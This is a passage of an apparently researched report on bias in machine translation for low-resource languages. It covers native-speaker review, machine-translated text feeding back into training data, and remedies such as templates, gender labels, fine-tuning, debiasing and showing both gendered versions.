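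### Names for communities and culture-specific words

Google Translate also gave some groups the wrong name in the Swahili sentences that native speakers checked for Zhang and colleagues. It translated "mixed-race" word for word instead of using the Swahili term *chotara*. For "Sikh" it produced *Msikh*, apparently the English word with the Swahili prefix for a person, instead of *Mkalasinga*. A reader who knows English could guess what *Msikh* means, so the mistake is easy to overlook. The study gives no count of wrong group names.

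A faithful translation should call a community by a name that is familiar in the language and acceptable to the people it describes. A Swahili speaker can judge whether a name for Sikhs is familiar, but a Sikh who speaks Swahili can better judge whether it is acceptable.

AI judges can miss such differences in tone. In the same study, one model completed a sentence about an age group with "they're still learning" in English and with *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") in Swahili. The AI judge treated the two as equivalent, but a native speaker did not, because *utoto* is harsher.

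Ordinary verbs can also identify a community. In their Bengali sentences about daily routines, Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "pray to God" in two ways, because Muslim and Hindu speakers refer to prayer differently. English uses the same phrase for both, so a system translating into Bengali could imply a religion that the source doesn't mention. They translated these sentences only into English and examined only the pronouns. A tester could translate "prays every morning" into Bengali with a Muslim name, a Hindu name and no name, then ask speakers from both communities what each translation implies. The same method could test for assumptions about caste by using surnames that local readers associate with particular castes.

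Errors with kinship terms are similarly easy to overlook. In the test by Pardasani and Singh, 2,758 of 4,500 outputs in Hindi, Korean and Tamil lacked an accepted term for the relative. Of these failures, 58% contained another kinship term from the test's list, so an output could look like a normal family message but address the wrong relative. Some outputs that passed also contained a second kinship term. This may be harmless in a wedding invitation, which can mention several relatives, so someone who knows the family relationship has to read the message to judge whether it is an error.

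Sometimes the target language has no equivalent for a source word. *Languages Still Left Behind* points out that Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, has no native word for the season "spring". A translator could borrow a word, describe the season or name the months, and any of these might be right, depending on the text. An automatic score based on one reference translation would penalise the alternatives. Native speakers can say which version readers would understand, and whether the sentence needs to mention spring at all.

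### A checklist for native-speaker review

A small team can check for most of these errors with a few hundred sentences and the following steps:

- Recruit at least two reviewers for each regional variety, and include people from the groups that the sentences describe.
- State who is speaking, to whom and about whom. Ask reviewers which level of respect they would use before they see the translation.
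- Show the source and the translation together, without naming the system that produced it. Have reviewers mark every added detail and every lost distinction.
- Show pairs of translations that differ only in the person's gender, religion or origin, and ask whether both people get the same respect.
- Ask reviewers to write down the word they would use for a group, relative or custom, and whether the people concerned would object to the system's word.
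- Mix in some translations by people. If reviewers object to those just as often, the problem may lie in the sentences or the instructions.
- Keep disagreements in the results, and report how many sentences the reviewers checked as well as how many contained each kind of error.

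## Correcting the training data

When native-speaker reviewers keep finding the same error, a developer can look for its cause in the training data, then remove some of the text, add balanced examples, label information that the sentences leave out, or ask speakers to write new text. Before choosing, the developer needs to know where the existing text came from, because in many low-resource languages much of it came from other translation systems.

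### How a system's choices return to its training data

Suppose a website machine-translates English articles into Bengali, and the system uses the respectful pronoun *teeni* for male teachers but the ordinary *shey* for female ones. A crawler collects the pages, and another developer trains a new system on them as if Bengali writers had written them. The new system may then make the same distinction, a loop that Ghosh and Chatterjee warn about.

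Machine text doesn't have to outnumber human text to cause this. In an invented example, Bengali writers use *teeni* for female teachers in 60% of sentences and *shey* in the other 40%, while the old system always uses *shey*. If machine translations make up a share m of the text, then

share of *shey* = m + 0.4 × (1 − m)

This exceeds 50% when m exceeds one-sixth. A new system that always picked the more common form would then write *shey* every time, although most Bengali writers do not. Real systems also use the rest of the sentence, so their output would change more gradually.

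Synthetic parallel data can have the same effect. In back-translation, an existing system generates only the source side, so the new system learns to write from human text. If a developer instead machine-translates English text into Bengali and trains on the result, the new system learns to write Bengali from the old system's output.

### How much of the web is machine translated

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues estimated how common machine translation is on the web by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. On an automatic quality measure, translations of sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than translations of sentences that appeared in only two. This suggests that machines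 produced most of the widely translated text.

Machine-translated text is more common in languages with less data. In the ten languages with the most data, a translated sentence appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in the lower-resource languages they studied, not just of the translated text.

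The evidence is indirect, and the researchers measured quality only between well-resourced languages such as German and Chinese. For the 36 languages with the least data, they couldn't calculate what share of all sentences had a translation. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made translation even easier. Languages that no translation system covered should have escaped the problem, but translation services have since added many of them.

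The machine-translated text also covers different subjects. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the widely translated sentences and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work. The articles appeared to have originated in English, probably to earn advertising money. The researchers didn't check them for stereotypes, but any assumptions about bosses and assistants in such articles could end up in the training text of dozens of languages.

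Well-meaning contributors can add to the problem by publishing machine-translated text in low-resource languages without the expertise to check it, as Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, Wikipedia editors restricted several paid contributors whose AI translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

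Some methods for collecting parallel data favour machine output. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, a widely used program for matching sentences across languages, rated machine translations as about 2.8% more similar to the source than human translations. A developer who keeps only the closest pairs may therefore keep too many machine translations.

Corral and Saralegi found a strong masculine default in a Basque–Spanish system that had no parent model. Its training pairs came from ParaCrawl, a collection of web text, and some of them may have been machine translations. The default could therefore have come partly from older systems, without anyone deliberately transferring it.

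### Whether stereotypes survive translation

Machine translation could also weaken a stereotype by translating it badly. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) offers some evidence, although it studied another problem. The researchers tested language models that look up documents before answering a question. They had no stereotyped documents in Chinese or Japanese, so they machine-translated a collection of English sentences.

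Two native speakers of each language rated 100 of the translations. They judged 90% of the Chinese translations and 79% of the Japanese ones fully faithful. Gender pronouns were missing from 2% of the Chinese translations and 16% of the Japanese ones, since Japanese speakers often leave pronouns out. According to the paper's appendix, the raters saw only the translations, so it is unclear how they judged faithfulness to the English.

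The translated stereotypes still influenced the models. When the text didn't settle the answer to a question about gender, the models followed the stereotype more often than they went against it. In Chinese, the gap was 9.0 percentage points without documents and 31.8 with stereotyped ones. In Japanese, it rose from 1.5 to 11.2.

The models read these documents just before answering, which probably has a stronger effect than seeing similar sentences once in training. Neither language is low-resource, and a worse translation system would lose more. Still, the pattern of losses suggests that in a language like Bengali, a sentence claiming that women can't drive would keep its stereotype, while a link between nurses and "she" would disappear because Bengali pronouns have no gender.

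### Filtering out machine translations

One remedy is to detect machine-translated text and delete it. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether language models could detect it in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were asked whether a person or a machine had translated each sentence, without seeing the original. They usually answered that a person had.

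On one Swahili test, GPT-5 recognised 75% of the human translations but only 14% of the machine ones. If a developer used it to filter 1,000 sentences, half of them machine-translated, the result would be:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 500 | 375 |
| Machine translations | 500 | 430 |
| Machine share | 50% | 53% |

The filter would discard a fifth of the data and slightly raise the proportion of machine text in what remains. On a second Swahili test, with more conversational text, GPT-5 identified 38% of the machine translations, and the same filter would reduce their share only to 44%.

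Classifiers trained for the task did better, especially on passages of several sentences. In Swahili, two such classifiers had an average accuracy of 55% to 66% on single sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and 62% to 84% on longer passages. But they had trained on output from the same translation systems that produced the Swahili test sentences. In English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested classifiers on output from systems not used in training, and the share of machine translations the classifiers caught was 6 to 12 percentage points lower. A web crawl contains output from many systems, including some that no longer exist.

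Given a few labelled examples, the three language models caught about 45% of low-quality machine translations but only 16% of high-quality ones. Filtering out the translations they catch would make the remaining text read better, but a fluent sentence can still contain the wrong pronoun.

Thompson and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that appear in many languages instead. This doesn't depend on how fluent the translation is, but it would also remove widely translated human work such as the Bible, so a developer would need a list of trusted sources to exempt. Another option is to remove pages that use common translation plug-ins. The ParaCrawl developers told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules of this kind remove most of their sentence pairs in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support. What remains may be cleaner, but there may be too little of it to train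 a system.

### Swapping the gender in each sentence

A developer can keep the existing text and correct its balance. In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies each sentence pair that mentions a person, reverses the gender in the copy, and trains on both versions. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) lists this among the main approaches that researchers have tried. Here is an invented pair:

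| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The tired doctor said she had closed the door | La doctora cansada dijo que había cerrado la puerta |
| Copy | The tired doctor said he had closed the door | El doctor cansado dijo que había cerrado la puerta |

Changing the doctor's gender changes one word in the English sentence, but in Spanish it changes the article, noun and adjective. The second *la* must stay because it goes with *puerta* (door), which is always feminine, and *cerrado* (closed) has the same form whoever closed the door. A program that swapped every gendered word would produce ungrammatical Spanish, and a translation system trained on that text would learn the errors.

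The program therefore has to work out which words describe the person. Software for Spanish can do much of this, but a low-resource language with similar grammar may have none. Names are also difficult. When Murillo and colleagues made masculine and feminine versions of their Spanish and English test sentences by hand, they had to find plausible substitutes for well-known people such as the racing driver Fernando Alonso.

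If the source language is genderless, the source sentences often contain nothing to swap. The Bengali sentence about the doctor is the same for a man and a woman, so augmentation would pair it once with "he is a doctor" and once with "she is a doctor". If the original data had 90 examples with "he" and 10 with "she", the augmented data would have 100 of each. But the Bengali still doesn't show which is right, and a system that picks the more probable word could write "he" for every doctor because of a tiny difference elsewhere in the data.

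Swapping could be more useful in the opposite direction. If an English sentence about a male teacher has a Bengali translation with *teeni*, a developer could change "he" to "she" in the English and keep *teeni* in the Bengali. The pair would then refer to a woman as respectfully as to a man. The developer would still have to change gendered nouns such as *shikkhok* and test whether the method works.

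### Balanced sentences from templates

Corral and Saralegi built balanced Basque–Spanish training data using names and words like "mother", the same clues as in their test sentences. A native speaker of both languages wrote 46 sentence patterns, such as "[name] wants to be a [job]", and set aside nine for testing. A program filled in the rest with 83 occupations and equal numbers of male and female names and nouns. The 27 training patterns that mention one person produced about 773,000 sentence pairs.

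They then continued training their basic system on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary text. For comparison, they collected about 42,000 sentences about each gender from Spanish Wikipedia biographies and machine-translated them into Basque. The translation couldn't introduce wrong gender endings, because Basque has no gender endings and the Spanish side stayed as people wrote it.

The table gives the percentage of women's occupations that each system translated with a masculine form. Some versions also had labels marking the gender of each name.

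| Added training data | One person | Two people | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 50.7 | 26.0 |
| Templates | 2.8 | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Templates and labels | 2.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Biographies | 40.1 | 49.2 | 15.8 |
| Biographies and labels | 25.3 | 50.0 | 1.9 |

Templates without labels almost eliminated the error in simple sentences but barely helped on Wikipedia. Much of the difference is due to names. The system had seen the test names during training, and when Corral and Saralegi withheld them, the error rate for women in simple sentences rose from 2.8% to 15.7%. On Wikipedia, most of the remaining errors involved foreign names, for which the system tended to use the masculine.

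Balancing also created a new error. In sentences about a man and a woman, the system often gave both the same gender, and the share of men's occupations translated in the feminine rose from 6.2% to 23.7%. An overall count of masculine and feminine forms could have hidden this, because errors in the two directions partly cancel out.

General translation quality hardly changed, with the BLEU score on news text going from 37.9 to 37.8. The method also needs little writing, which helps a team with one or two fluent writers. Ten patterns about one person and ten about two worked nearly as well as the full set, and simple patterns worked at least as well as complicated ones. The variety of patterns mattered more than the number of training sentences. With that number held equal, using ten patterns of each kind reduced the error rate in simple sentences to 1.7%, compared with 7.7% for one of each.

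These results cover one language pair, and the Wikipedia test had only 100 sentences per gender. The system had no parent model, so the experiment shows that templates can correct a masculine default, but not that they can remove an imported stereotype. The templates also don't help with sentences that contain no name, such as "that person is a doctor".

### Labelling gender in the source

Labels give the system information that is missing from the source sentence or that the system might overlook. Corral and Saralegi describe an early version from 2018, in which Vanmassenhove and colleagues labeled each source sentence with the speaker's gender. For example, the English sentence "I am happy" would carry a female label when its French translation has *heureuse* and a male one when it has *heureux*. Once the system has learned the labels, a user can add the right one to a new sentence.

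Corral and Saralegi labelled individual words instead. In the Basque for "Mikel wants to be a nurse", the name gets a male label and every other word gets a zero, so the system must infer that the word for "nurse" should agree with Mikel. Some other methods label the occupation directly, but they need a program to determine who the nurse is, which is harder than looking up a name.

The labels reduced the error on Wikipedia from 24.7% to 5.7%, probably because the system no longer had to guess the gender of unfamiliar names. They may have contributed less to the perfect score on sentences about two people, because the labelled system, unlike the unlabelled one, had also trained on templates with two people. Adding labels to the biographies, which mention only one person each, left the error on sentences about two people at about 50%, so the labels clearly aren't enough by themselves.

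In a low-resource setting, labels could come from several places:

- **Lists of names.** Speakers can compile these and add to them later without retraining the system. The lists will miss foreign names, and some names fit people of any gender.
- **Public records about the person.** Corral and Saralegi used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender of people in Wikipedia biographies. Few people outside public life have an entry.
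- **Notes made when the text was collected.** A writer or translator can record who is speaking and to whom, as Meta's translators could see in the notes for *Omnilingual MT*. The same notes could supply labels for the level of respect.
- **The person who wants the translation.** This is the most reliable source for a sentence about oneself, but it requires the system to ask.

If another model guesses the missing gender labels and marks an unnamed doctor as male, it puts the stereotype back into the training data, where the label makes it look like a fact. It is safer to leave people unlabelled when their gender is unknown. Corral and Saralegi used only male and female labels, which they acknowledge simplifies reality. Nonbinary people would need their own label and translations that match it.

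### Collecting text from speakers

Filtering and balancing can't add expressions that a language's speakers use but that are missing from its web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the South African research group Data Science for Social Impact, describes a current attempt to build a larger collection for African languages. The group examined Common Crawl and found that only 0.057% of its pages were in an African language. The archive recognised 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages.

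Data Science for Social Impact found that most African text had the wrong language label, lay outside the crawl or had never been online. Better language identification can recover mislabelled pages, and a wider crawl can find missing ones, but both may also bring in more machine translations. Text that was never online is less likely to contain machine translations, but someone has to obtain it from its writers or ask speakers to write more.

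Professional translation is another way to get new text. *SMOL* (2025) offers professionally translated parallel data for 115 under-represented languages. Good translators can avoid a machine's mistakes with pronouns and forms of respect, but the topics and people still come from the source text. If that text never mentions a mother's brother or an elderly neighbour, the translation won't show how speakers of the target language address them.

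A team could instead ask speakers to write in their own language about a day at the market, a wedding invitation or a complaint to an official. These subjects naturally involve jobs, relatives and levels of respect. Speakers could then translate their texts into English, which would provide sentence pairs in which the low-resource text was written first.

The team has to earn people's participation. Ghosh and Chatterjee point out that some communities may refuse because of how outsiders have treated them, and that it is unfair to collect their language without giving anything back. They suggest asking each community what would help, such as donations to immersion schools or language camps. They also warn that a plan suited to Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, may be insensitive for an endangered Indigenous language.

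Pay should cover the time careful writing takes. A low rate per word rewards speed, and machine translation is often the fastest way to produce text. Before agreeing, contributors should know who may use their writing, whether companies may sell systems trained on it, and whether their names will appear. They should also know that deleting a text from the collection later won't remove its influence from models already trained on it. A second speaker, ideally from the same region, should read each text and mark anything that sounds translated.

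New writing alone can't dilute a badly contaminated crawl. In the invented example about *shey* and *teeni*, machine output had to stay below a sixth of the text. If half of the crawl were machine translations, the team would need new text twice the size of the whole crawl to reach that level. It makes more sense to also filter the crawl and repeat the speakers' text in training to give it extra weight. Repetition adds no variety, though, so the team still needs many writers.

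### Stereotypes in local text

One objection is that local writers have stereotypes too. Hindi Wikipedia uses respectful forms less often for women than for men. A system that learned Hindi only from those articles could reproduce the gap without any influence from English, and the source would matter little to a woman it addressed too casually.

Speakers who correct the training data can decide how to treat their own stereotypes. Bengali speakers are already debating this. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the growing use of *shikkhok* for a teacher of any gender, which is a choice by speakers to change an older habit. A Bengali team could select more recent writing that follows this usage or write new examples of it, while a developer who knows only English may not notice that option.

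There is a good argument for letting speakers of a language decide what to correct, but this doesn't guarantee a fair result. Speakers disagree, and those with the most education or the best internet access may write most of the text. If a team asks only these contributors, it may keep a stereotype about women, a lower caste or a religious minority because most of them see nothing wrong with it. The people being stereotyped should therefore take part in the decision, and the team should record any disagreement.

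The development team should record where and when each text was written, whether it is a translation, and any personal details the writers agree to share. The team needs these records to correct the data later. For example, if speakers decide that older texts describe women too disrespectfully, the team can give those texts less weight and retrain the system without discarding the rest of the collection.

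## Correcting the model and what it shows the user

Many teams start from a finished model and can't afford to retrain it on better data, but they can train it a little further, edit its parameters or change what the user sees. Which of these works depends on whether the source sentence indicates the person's gender. A better model can translate "The doctor finished her work" correctly because "her" indicates that the doctor is a woman. But no correction to the model can reveal the doctor's gender in the Bengali sentence *shey ekjon daktar* ("he or she is a doctor").

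### Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) built their set from 388 English sentences covering 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated the sentences by machine into German, Spanish and Hebrew and checked the results by hand. Fine-tuning took minutes on one graphics processor. The Hebrew system is the closest to a low-resource one, since it had only 185,000 sentence pairs and started from the parameters of the English–German system.

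A model that trains on such repetitive sentences soon gets worse at translating others. Saunders and Byrne limited this by stopping early or by adding a penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, for changing parameters that mattered to the original model:

training loss = error on new sentences + λ × sum of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

If two parameters each change by 0.2, the one with an importance of 10 adds 0.4 to the sum, while the one with an importance of 0.1 adds 0.004. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

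They also tried rescoring. The original model translates the sentence, and a program lists versions of the translation with different gender forms, such as *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin* for a doctor. The fine-tuned model then picks the most probable version. Because it can change only the gender forms, it does little harm to the rest of the translation.

The table gives BLEU scores on ordinary text and gender accuracy on WinoMT, the test set of English sentences in which a pronoun shows a worker's gender.

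| System | German BLEU | German accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned fully | 36.5 | 85.3 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 42.2 | 74.2 | 23.3 | 65.2 |
| Original, rescored by the fully fine-tuned model | 42.5 | 81.7 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

Rescoring kept about 85% of the accuracy gain in German but less than 60% in Hebrew. It can only help if the original translation contains some form of the right occupation word, and the Hebrew system was weak. Other systems with little training data will probably have the same problem.

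Some of the improvement came from learning job titles. When Saunders and Byrne removed WinoMT's occupations from the fine-tuning set, the Hebrew model whose fine-tuning stopped early reached 56.5% accuracy instead of 65.7%. Even so, the small set worked better than a much larger one made by swapping genders in real English sentences and machine-translating the results. The larger set raised German accuracy to only 64.0% and lowered Hebrew accuracy to 48.3%.

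A team can also rescore the output of a commercial service without access to its model. Rescoring raised the accuracy of Google Translate's 2019 Hebrew translations from 53.7% to 64.6%. The experiment didn't include a Hebrew system trained without the German parent, so it doesn't show whether these methods remove imported stereotypes in particular.

### Making the encoder keep gender clues

Probing had suggested that a shared encoder can lose gender clues such as "her". In *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023) trained the encoder to keep them. They selected sentence pairs whose English sentence had gendered words for only men or only women, and balanced the two groups. They then fine-tuned the model so that English sentences about the same gender got similar representations and sentences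 about different genders got dissimilar ones. To protect translation quality, they also kept training the model on ordinary translation and on imitating its original outputs.

For a sentence compared with one other of the same gender and one of the opposite gender, the added loss is

loss = −log [e^(same/τ) / (e^(same/τ) + e^(opposite/τ))]

Here "same" and "opposite" are the similarities to the two sentences, and τ is a setting. In an invented example with τ = 0.2, if both similarities are 0.8, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to the opposite-gender sentence falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.05.

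Lee and colleagues used a contrastive method to fine-tune SMaLL-100, a compact multilingual model, on English–German data only. Gender accuracy on WinoMT rose from 57.4% to 84.7% in German and from 45.0% to 65.5% on average in the test's other languages, with no loss in BLEU. Fine-tuning the same model on the 388 sentences by Saunders and Byrne raised accuracy to 78.0% in German but to only 52.7% in the other languages. The contrastive method also reduced the stereotype gap in the *No Language Left Behind* model from 24.5 to 6.1 points, but lowered BLEU by about half a point.

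Accuracy was only 3.6 points lower on average after fine-tuning on English–Turkish data than on English–German data. Turkish has no gender endings to learn, so the correction must have changed how the model processes English. Lee and colleagues tested only English source sentences, so the correction may not change how the model processes Bengali or Basque. Most of the target languages were also well resourced.

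Newer translation systems often use general language models, which have a decoder but no separate encoder. Manna and colleagues found that these were generally no better at handling gender than older encoder-decoder systems. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, improved their use of context and reduced their tendency to default to masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026) proposes having people label gender in English–Italian translations and then training models to prefer the correct versions, but it doesn't test this.

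### Training a system to leave gender open

In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) fine-tuned mBART-50, an older translation model, on sentences from Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, which are genderless languages. Some of the sentences give no clue to a person's gender. In one Turkish example, "Sally and Adam are rivals" is followed by a sentence saying that one of them runs faster, without showing which. Before fine-tuning, mBART-50 translated the second sentence as "He runs faster", as did Google Translate and GPT-4. After fine-tuning, mBART-50 translated it as "One runs faster".

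In sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun, the fine-tuned model used a neutral one 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. The gap is wide partly because the reference translations use "one" wherever the gender is unknown, as it is in about 60% of the full dataset. GPT-4 was right in 89% of the sentences that contained a clue to the gender.

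The fine-tuned model also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Indonesian alone improved results for Persian, an unrelated language with a different script. A team may therefore not need correction data in every language. But on ordinary text, scores on COMET, the learned measure of translation quality, fell in all six languages tested, for example from 0.07 to −0.11 for Turkish. Many readers would also find "one" odd in these sentences. "They" might sound more natural, but Zahraei and Emami avoided it because it can be read as a plural.

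### Whether corrections made in English carry over

Teams often have more correction data in English than in the language they are working on. Researchers have tested whether English data is enough to correct a model in other languages, mostly with language models that aren't used for translation. A common method, SentenceDebias, compares representations of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she" to find a direction associated with gender. It then removes that direction from the model's final representations.

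In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) applied five methods for reducing bias to multilingual BERT in English, French, German and Dutch. SentenceDebias did best, reducing bias by an average of 13%. Their bias score measures how far the share of pairs in which a model chooses the stereotyped sentence is from 50%. When they used English data, the score fell from 9.3 to 6.6 points in German and from 17.7 to 15.1 in Dutch, but it rose from 6.1 to 7.8 in English, where there was little bias to remove. The test used three samples of only 40 sentence pairs, and the four languages are closely related.

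*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) extended the comparison to Thai and Indonesian, using the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. SentenceDebias with English data reduced the bias score by 34% in Thai and 23% in Indonesian, compared with 22% in English. Training on English sentences with the social groups swapped reduced it by 13% in English but by only about 4% to 5% in the other two languages. The choice of method may therefore matter more than the amount of English data.

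However, Zhou and Lu's test used American stereotypes translated with Google Translate, so the test can't show whether the correction affected Thai stereotypes that Americans don't share. Poor comprehension can also lower a model's bias score, which is how Zhou and Lu explain Qwen 2.5's low score in Thai. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) found that English corrections only slightly improved the newer model Aya-expanse. The corrections carried over better when the researchers first mapped the languages into a shared space.

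Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, offer more direct evidence, because they edited ALMA-R, a language model trained to translate. They ran it on prompts about 219 occupations to find the signals that linked each job to a gender, then changed 11 layers to weaken those signals. They used pairs such as "king" and "queen" to identify the gender information to keep. These are the results when all the prompts were in English:

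| From English into | Stereotype gap, before → after | Male–female gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 30.5 → 28.5 | 3.7 → 11.1 |
| Czech | 26.3 → 21.2 | 2.1 → 7.9 |
| Russian | 10.2 → 7.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 |

The English edits reduced stereotyping in all three languages but widened the system's advantage in translating men over women. German prompts reduced the Czech stereotype gap further, to 15.1, but widened the Czech male–female gap to 21.6. With prompts in the target language, Czech translation quality also fell, from a COMET score of 89.7 to 88.5. A developer who checked only the stereotype gap would miss both the wider male–female gap and the drop in quality.

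The occupations came from a list that labels stereotypes in English. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that women made up more than 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, but only 36% in the United States. A correction that treats "doctor" as a masculine stereotype could therefore target an association that is weak or even reversed in Latvian. Borrowed corrections can import foreign assumptions too, so local speakers should check the list first.

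### Mixed results in Spanish

A test in Spanish suggests why local stereotypes need separate attention. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, wrote or adapted 4,156 questions for Latin America, many based on local sayings. As in BBQ, a model could answer that the text doesn't say. The score is 0 for a model that makes no errors:

bias = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (errors against the marginalised group − errors against the other group)²]

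They also asked six models matching questions in English and Spanish. When the text left the answer unclear, four models scored worse in Spanish according to the detailed results, although the number given in the paper's main text is three. When the text gave the answer, all six did worse in English.

Robles and colleagues conclude that English bias corrections don't transfer effectively to Spanish. The evidence is weaker than that, because they compared finished models and didn't apply a correction themselves. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. For unclear questions in Spanish, Llama 3.1 scored

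√(0.551² + 0.158²) ≈ 0.57

If its errors had affected both groups equally, it would still have scored 0.55.

The differences between topics are more informative. On unclear questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.006 for gender and 0.514 for migrants. The researchers adapted nearly all the gender questions from the English BBQ, but based the migrant questions on posts from Latin American social media, where Venezuelans are a common target. Developers who correct a model using English tests may miss these stereotypes. But the migrant questions may be harder, so this comparison alone can't show that the source of the questions explains the gap.

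### Showing both versions

When the source doesn't state a person's gender, the system can offer more than one translation. Johnson (2018) acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that Google Translate used to translate the Turkish *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor". In December 2018, it began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". At launch, this worked for Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English and for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, according to PPC Land's *google translate now providing translations in both genders*.

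Google describes the original method in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The system detected whether a query left gender open, generated a translation for each gender and checked both for accuracy. Google later extended the feature to English sentences translated into Spanish. A newer version translates the sentence once and uses a second model to switch the gender. The second model must be trained for each language, which is an obstacle for languages with little text.

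Google Translate doesn't always show both gendered versions of a translation, even for languages it supports. An older copy of Google's help page *Get gendered translations* says the feature covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. In June 2026, Google still noted that the feature didn't work with all Google Translate options, and directed users who saw only one translation to a list of supported languages and text lengths.

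General language models can produce both versions from a prompt, without a separate switching model. Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 eight examples of English sentences, most with a masculine and a feminine translation, and asked for the same with new sentences. They compared it with the single translations from the *No Language Left Behind* model:

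| Average BLEU against | *No Language Left Behind* | Llama 2, matching version |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine references | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Feminine references | 28.7 | 39.6 |

The feminine versions were almost as good as the masculine ones. GPT-4o did slightly better on the feminine versions. But Llama 2 sometimes left a masculine ending in a feminine sentence, and occasionally produced only one version or none. It also covers far fewer languages than the dedicated model, and Sánchez and colleagues tested only languages in Llama 2's training text, so the method may fail for the smallest languages.

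Showing two versions can also introduce errors. When the English sentence made the person's gender clear, Llama 2's feminine version got the gender right less often than its ordinary translation in all six languages tested. In Spanish, accuracy was 34% for the feminine version and 50% for the ordinary one. A system should offer a choice only after checking, ideally across the whole document, that the source leaves the person's gender open.

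Showing every possible version is also impractical for long texts, since three people of unknown gender give 2³ = 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. Letting the user set each person's gender once for the whole text is more practical. Subtitles have no room for alternatives, and a Bengali speaker who can't read Spanish can't choose between *médico* and *médica* unless the labels are in Bengali. Offering only masculine and feminine versions also leaves out nonbinary people, whom Google said its initial launch didn't cover.

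### Neutral forms and questions to the user

A neutral translation, such as "they are a doctor", which Ghosh and Caliskan prefer, avoids choosing a gender and suits a reader who doesn't know the person. But if the source uses *shikkhika*, "they are a teacher" omits that the teacher is a woman. Readers may also take "they" to mean several people if the text has just mentioned a group.

Neutral translation is harder in languages with grammatical gender. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested prompts that encouraged inclusive forms in English-to-French translation. The prompts improved the inclusive translations but tended to lower BLEU scores for masculine and feminine ones, and the masculine translations still scored highest. A team should therefore use such a prompt only when someone wants an inclusive form or the source calls for one.

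Asking the user is the best option when the user wrote the text. Someone translating "I am tired" into Spanish can say whether to use *cansado* or *cansada*, and a parent writing to a teacher in Bengali can say how formal to be. Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Pilault and others that uses repeated prompting to clarify ambiguous source sentences. This is a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show whether users would tolerate the questions.

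When a translation system asks about a person's gender, the reader often can't answer. Someone translating a Bengali news story may not know whether the doctor in it is a woman, and forcing an answer would replace the system's guess with the reader's. The system should offer "I don't know" as an answer and then use a gender-neutral form where the target language has one. It should ask only when the answer would change the translation, and it shouldn't store a person's gender for later use without permission.

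### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Experiments support the gender remedies in the table, but mostly in languages with plenty of text. The remedies for respect are untested extensions of the same ideas. For invented cultural details, the main evidence is the Quechua study, where help from a dictionary greatly reduced complete mistranslations.

Before using the table, a team should check whether the source contains the missing information. It should keep its test sentences out of the correction data and measure ordinary translation quality before and after each change.

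| Symptom | First remedy to try | Test that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine default | If the source states the gender, fine-tune on a small balanced set. If not, show both versions or use a neutral form. | Women and men get the right gender equally often when the source states it. When it doesn't, the output no longer chooses for the user. |
| Occupational stereotype | Fine-tune the model to follow gender clues, using occupations that local speakers have checked. | Accuracy becomes similar for workers who fit the stereotype and those who don't, without a wider gap between men and women. |
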